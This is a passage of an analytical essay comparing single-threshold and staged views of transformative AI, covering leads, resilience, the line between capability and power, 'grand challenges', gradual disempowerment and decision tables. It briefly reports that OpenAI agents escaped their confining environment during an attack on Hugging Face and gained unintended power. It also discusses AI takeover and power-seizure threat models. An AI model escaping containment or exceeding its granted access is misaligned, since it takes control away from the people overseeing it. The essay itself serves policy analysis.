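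### Who gets there first

Someone who expects a single threshold also has to worry about who reaches it. At present, even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a ruler who replaced them with loyal AI could rule without their cooperation. They want data centres and suppliers of chipmaking equipment to be spread across several democracies, and the best AI to be available to many parties.

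A lead is worth more if progress accelerates. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a company that is six months ahead is one doubling ahead. If automated research then shortens the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead becomes six doublings, or a 64-fold advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that if economic growth kept speeding up, an economy with a small head start would gain a growing proportional lead.

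This reasoning leads to two conflicting policies. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and protect their advantage in computing power. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China take the lead, and he supports chip export restrictions and stronger protection against model theft. But keeping one side far ahead may also give it the decisive lead that everyone else fears.

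MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China agree, before either knows who will win, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most people would rather have a fifth of the world's resources for certain than a one-in-five chance of all of them, because the first fifth is worth more to them than the last. If satisfaction grows with the square root of resources, the guarantee provides about 45% of the satisfaction of having everything, while the gamble provides 20% on average. Once one side has clearly won, it has no reason to sign. Each side must also believe that the other would keep its promise after gaining overwhelming power, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

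### Preparing for decades of adjustment

Narayanan and Kapoor give almost the opposite advice about leads. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so no country could keep its methods secret for long. They put Chinese developers at most 6 to 12 months behind in 2025. Export controls might widen the gap by a few months, which matters little if the benefits take decades to spread.

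They would rather governments helped people use AI. Drawing on Ding's argument about how technologies spread, they attribute America's advantage to its digital records, cloud computing and trained workforce, all areas where China lags. A government that accepted this argument would spend less time on who has the best model and more on whether hospitals keep records that software can read.

They also reject a Manhattan Project for AGI, because the government wouldn't know when the project had succeeded or how much more money it needed, and better models wouldn't remove the obstacles to using them. They think businesses should run careful experiments before automating important work, rather than rush to buy half-finished products.

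In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience the main defence against disasters. Resilience means limiting the damage from whatever goes wrong, including things nobody predicted. Governments would hire technical experts, require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences outside the AI system, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They think this would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one company's model could then affect everyone.

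Resilience is useful under every picture. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want stocks of protective equipment, systems to detect new diseases and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in indoor air, and all of these would help against an ordinary pandemic. People disagree about whether resilience is enough. A country can recover from an attack on its power grid, but resilience only helps if people are still in a position to carry out the recovery.

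### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people will remain in control because they distinguish capability from power. They illustrate the distinction with Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", which includes both. Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, but ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions also require someone to give the AI an account, a budget and the authority to act. A company could still require a person to approve every purchase, however capable its AI is.

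They expect businesses to keep such controls because unsafe products fail, and want regulation where that incentive is too weak. For example, Uber gave up developing self-driving cars after one killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a woman along a street in 2023. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, is still operating.

However, competition also rewards firms for giving AI more power. If one bank's staff take a day to approve a loan and a rival's AI takes a minute, customers may switch to the rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same pressure between countries, with careful countries lowering their standards to keep up.

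Both arguments seem right, but for different kinds of mistake. A car crash is immediate, public and easy to trace to the company that caused it. A slightly unfair lending system may harm people for years before anyone notices, and the bank itself may not suffer. Commercial incentives therefore probably protect people well against failures like the crash but badly against failures like the unfair lending. Limiting AI is even harder in war, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI for later work, which is a large omission in an argument about whether people will limit what AI can do.

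In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to confine them. That environment was arguably badly designed, and OpenAI could improve it. But the escape also shows that a system good enough at hacking can use that capability to gain power that nobody meant to give it. The distinction between capability and power is still useful because it directs attention to permissions, passwords and network connections, which people can change today. However, developers can't assume that an environment that confined one model will also confine the next one.

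### Hard decisions in quick succession

On the fast version of the staged view, neither a single safety effort nor decades of gradual adjustment would be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "grand challenges", developments whose handling could noticeably change how good the future is. AI takeover is one, but they also include new weapons, a human seizure of power and technologies that let a regime preserve its values indefinitely.

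Some of their examples sound much stranger. They calculate that insect-sized armed drones, one for every person on Earth, would all fit in a large aircraft hangar. They also ask who should own resources in space, and whether a digital being that can copy itself should get one vote per copy, which would give the most political power to whichever being copied itself fastest.

One natural approach is to solve alignment first and leave all other problems to superintelligent AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, if AI will soon be much better at discovering drugs, extra human effort to find them today has little lasting value. They propose several tests for whether a problem can wait.

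| Problem | Can people leave it to later AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Mostly | Later AI would quickly overtake today's extra effort |
| A small group seizing power with AI's help | No | It could happen first, and the group would then control the later AI |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | Not entirely | Countries are setting precedents now |
| A deal between rivals to share power | No | The winner would no longer have a reason to agree |
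| Training officials and reforming institutions | No | People and elections don't speed up |
| Settling other star systems | Yes, if countries first agree to wait | A temporary ban would give people time to take advice |

The second row is the most persuasive. An ambitious general who already has an army needs much less AI capability to seize power than an AI starting with nothing, so a human takeover could become possible earlier. A superintelligence that obeyed the general wouldn't restore democracy afterwards.

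Even a helpful superintelligence would help only people able and willing to consult it. Purchasing rules or worries about secret data might keep officials from using the best AI in an emergency. Officials might also ignore good advice, as they sometimes do with human advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove these obstacles early and test AI advisers before anyone depends on them. This is one of the few recommendations that Narayanan and Kapoor's readers could accept almost unchanged, since it would also spread the use of AI.

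### Where people have the most influence

No one can work on every grand challenge, so people need some way to choose. Forethought argues that people today may have more leverage over the early transformations than over later ones.

The main argument for focusing on the first transformation is that only people active before it can prepare for it, whereas people in 2035 can still work on the problems of 2036. More people will be paying attention to AI by the time later problems approach, and huge amounts of AI labour may be available to work on them. Early changes are also easier to predict, so effort spent preparing for them is less likely to be wasted. If they go well, they may leave people better equipped for later changes.

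People might even change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Forethought thinks a sudden intelligence explosion in an otherwise unprepared world would be unusually dangerous, and suggests speeding up applications that help people reason and coordinate without doing much to bring superintelligence closer. This is appealing but difficult, because a tool that helps a parliament weigh arguments would probably also help an AI company plan its research.

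Forethought also acknowledges limits to the leverage argument. The earliest changes will tend to be smaller than later ones, and some later problems need preparation now because treaties and institutions take so long to establish. If early work is 20 times as effective but the early change matters only a hundredth as much, working on the later problem is still the better choice. The promise of abundant AI labour also depends on people being able to trust it.

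### How each picture can mislead

The single-threshold view can encourage the race that its supporters fear, because telling governments that the first AGI will decide everything makes recklessness look more reasonable. In the earlier example, cutting corners was the better choice because each country considered losing the race as bad as a disaster. Suppose instead that coming second is half as good as winning. A country that stays careful while its rival does too then scores 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.71. If it cuts corners alone, it scores 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.68. It now does better by being careful, although the technology and the odds are the same.

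Panic is another danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country that sees a rival pulling far ahead might attack while it still can. A false belief that the rival was weeks from a decisive threshold could be enough to prompt such an attack.

Some people may also make the opposite mistake of waiting for a signal before they act. A minister who plans to act once AGI arrives will find that experts still disagree about whether it has arrived.

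The slow view can make people complacent. Narayanan and Kapoor tell policymakers not to be, but someone who remembers only that technology takes decades to spread may conclude from flat profits that nothing urgent can be happening inside AI companies.

A slow transformation could also end badly without any emergency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their societies even if no AI tried to take it. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, governments and businesses will have much less reason to serve them. Citizens might still vote, but a general strike would put less pressure on a government that gets its income from AI companies.

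If organisations handed a tenth of the remaining human decisions to AI every year, people would make about 35% of the decisions they make now after ten years and 12% after twenty. Each step could be sensible, and there would be no obvious year in which to object. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that people can choose how much power AI gets, because thousands of separate choices can produce an outcome nobody chose. The change would also be slow enough to measure, and a government could track how many important decisions still have a person who understands them and can reverse them.

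### Three policies under three futures

Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for a range of futures, as military planners do, without first agreeing on which is most likely. A small decision table illustrates this, using invented losses from 0 (no loss) to 100 (the worst possible loss).

Three policies have the same budget. *Threshold first* spends most of it on safety research, security at AI companies and readiness to slow down. *Diffusion first* spends most of it on training, adoption and rules for each industry. *Split effort* divides the money between the two.

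| Policy | Single threshold | Fast stages | Slow stages | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold first | 40 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Diffusion first | 90 | 65 | 5 | 90 |
| Split effort | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Splitting the effort has the smallest worst-case loss. It also does best under fast stages, assuming that a rapid series of changes needs both safe AI and capable institutions. Someone confident about which future will occur might still choose a different policy. The next table shows each policy's average loss, weighted by three sets of beliefs.

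| Chance of single threshold / fast stages / slow stages | Threshold first | Diffusion first | Split effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 10% / 10% | 41.5 | 79 | 45 |
| One third each | 45 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 38 | 19.5 | 20.5 |

If the other two futures are equally likely, *threshold first* is the best choice only for someone at least about 69% sure of a single threshold, and *diffusion first* only for someone at least about 78% sure of slow stages. Even someone 80% sure of slow stages loses only one point on average by splitting the effort, and the worst case improves from 90 to 50.

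Splitting does best in the table, which is based on the assumption that a half-funded safety programme provides most of the benefit of a fully funded one. But a half-funded programme that leaves one fatal problem unsolved may be barely better than none. If the loss from split effort under a single threshold is 65 instead of 50, *threshold first* has the smallest worst-case loss, and a person needs to be only about 47% sure of a single threshold to prefer it.
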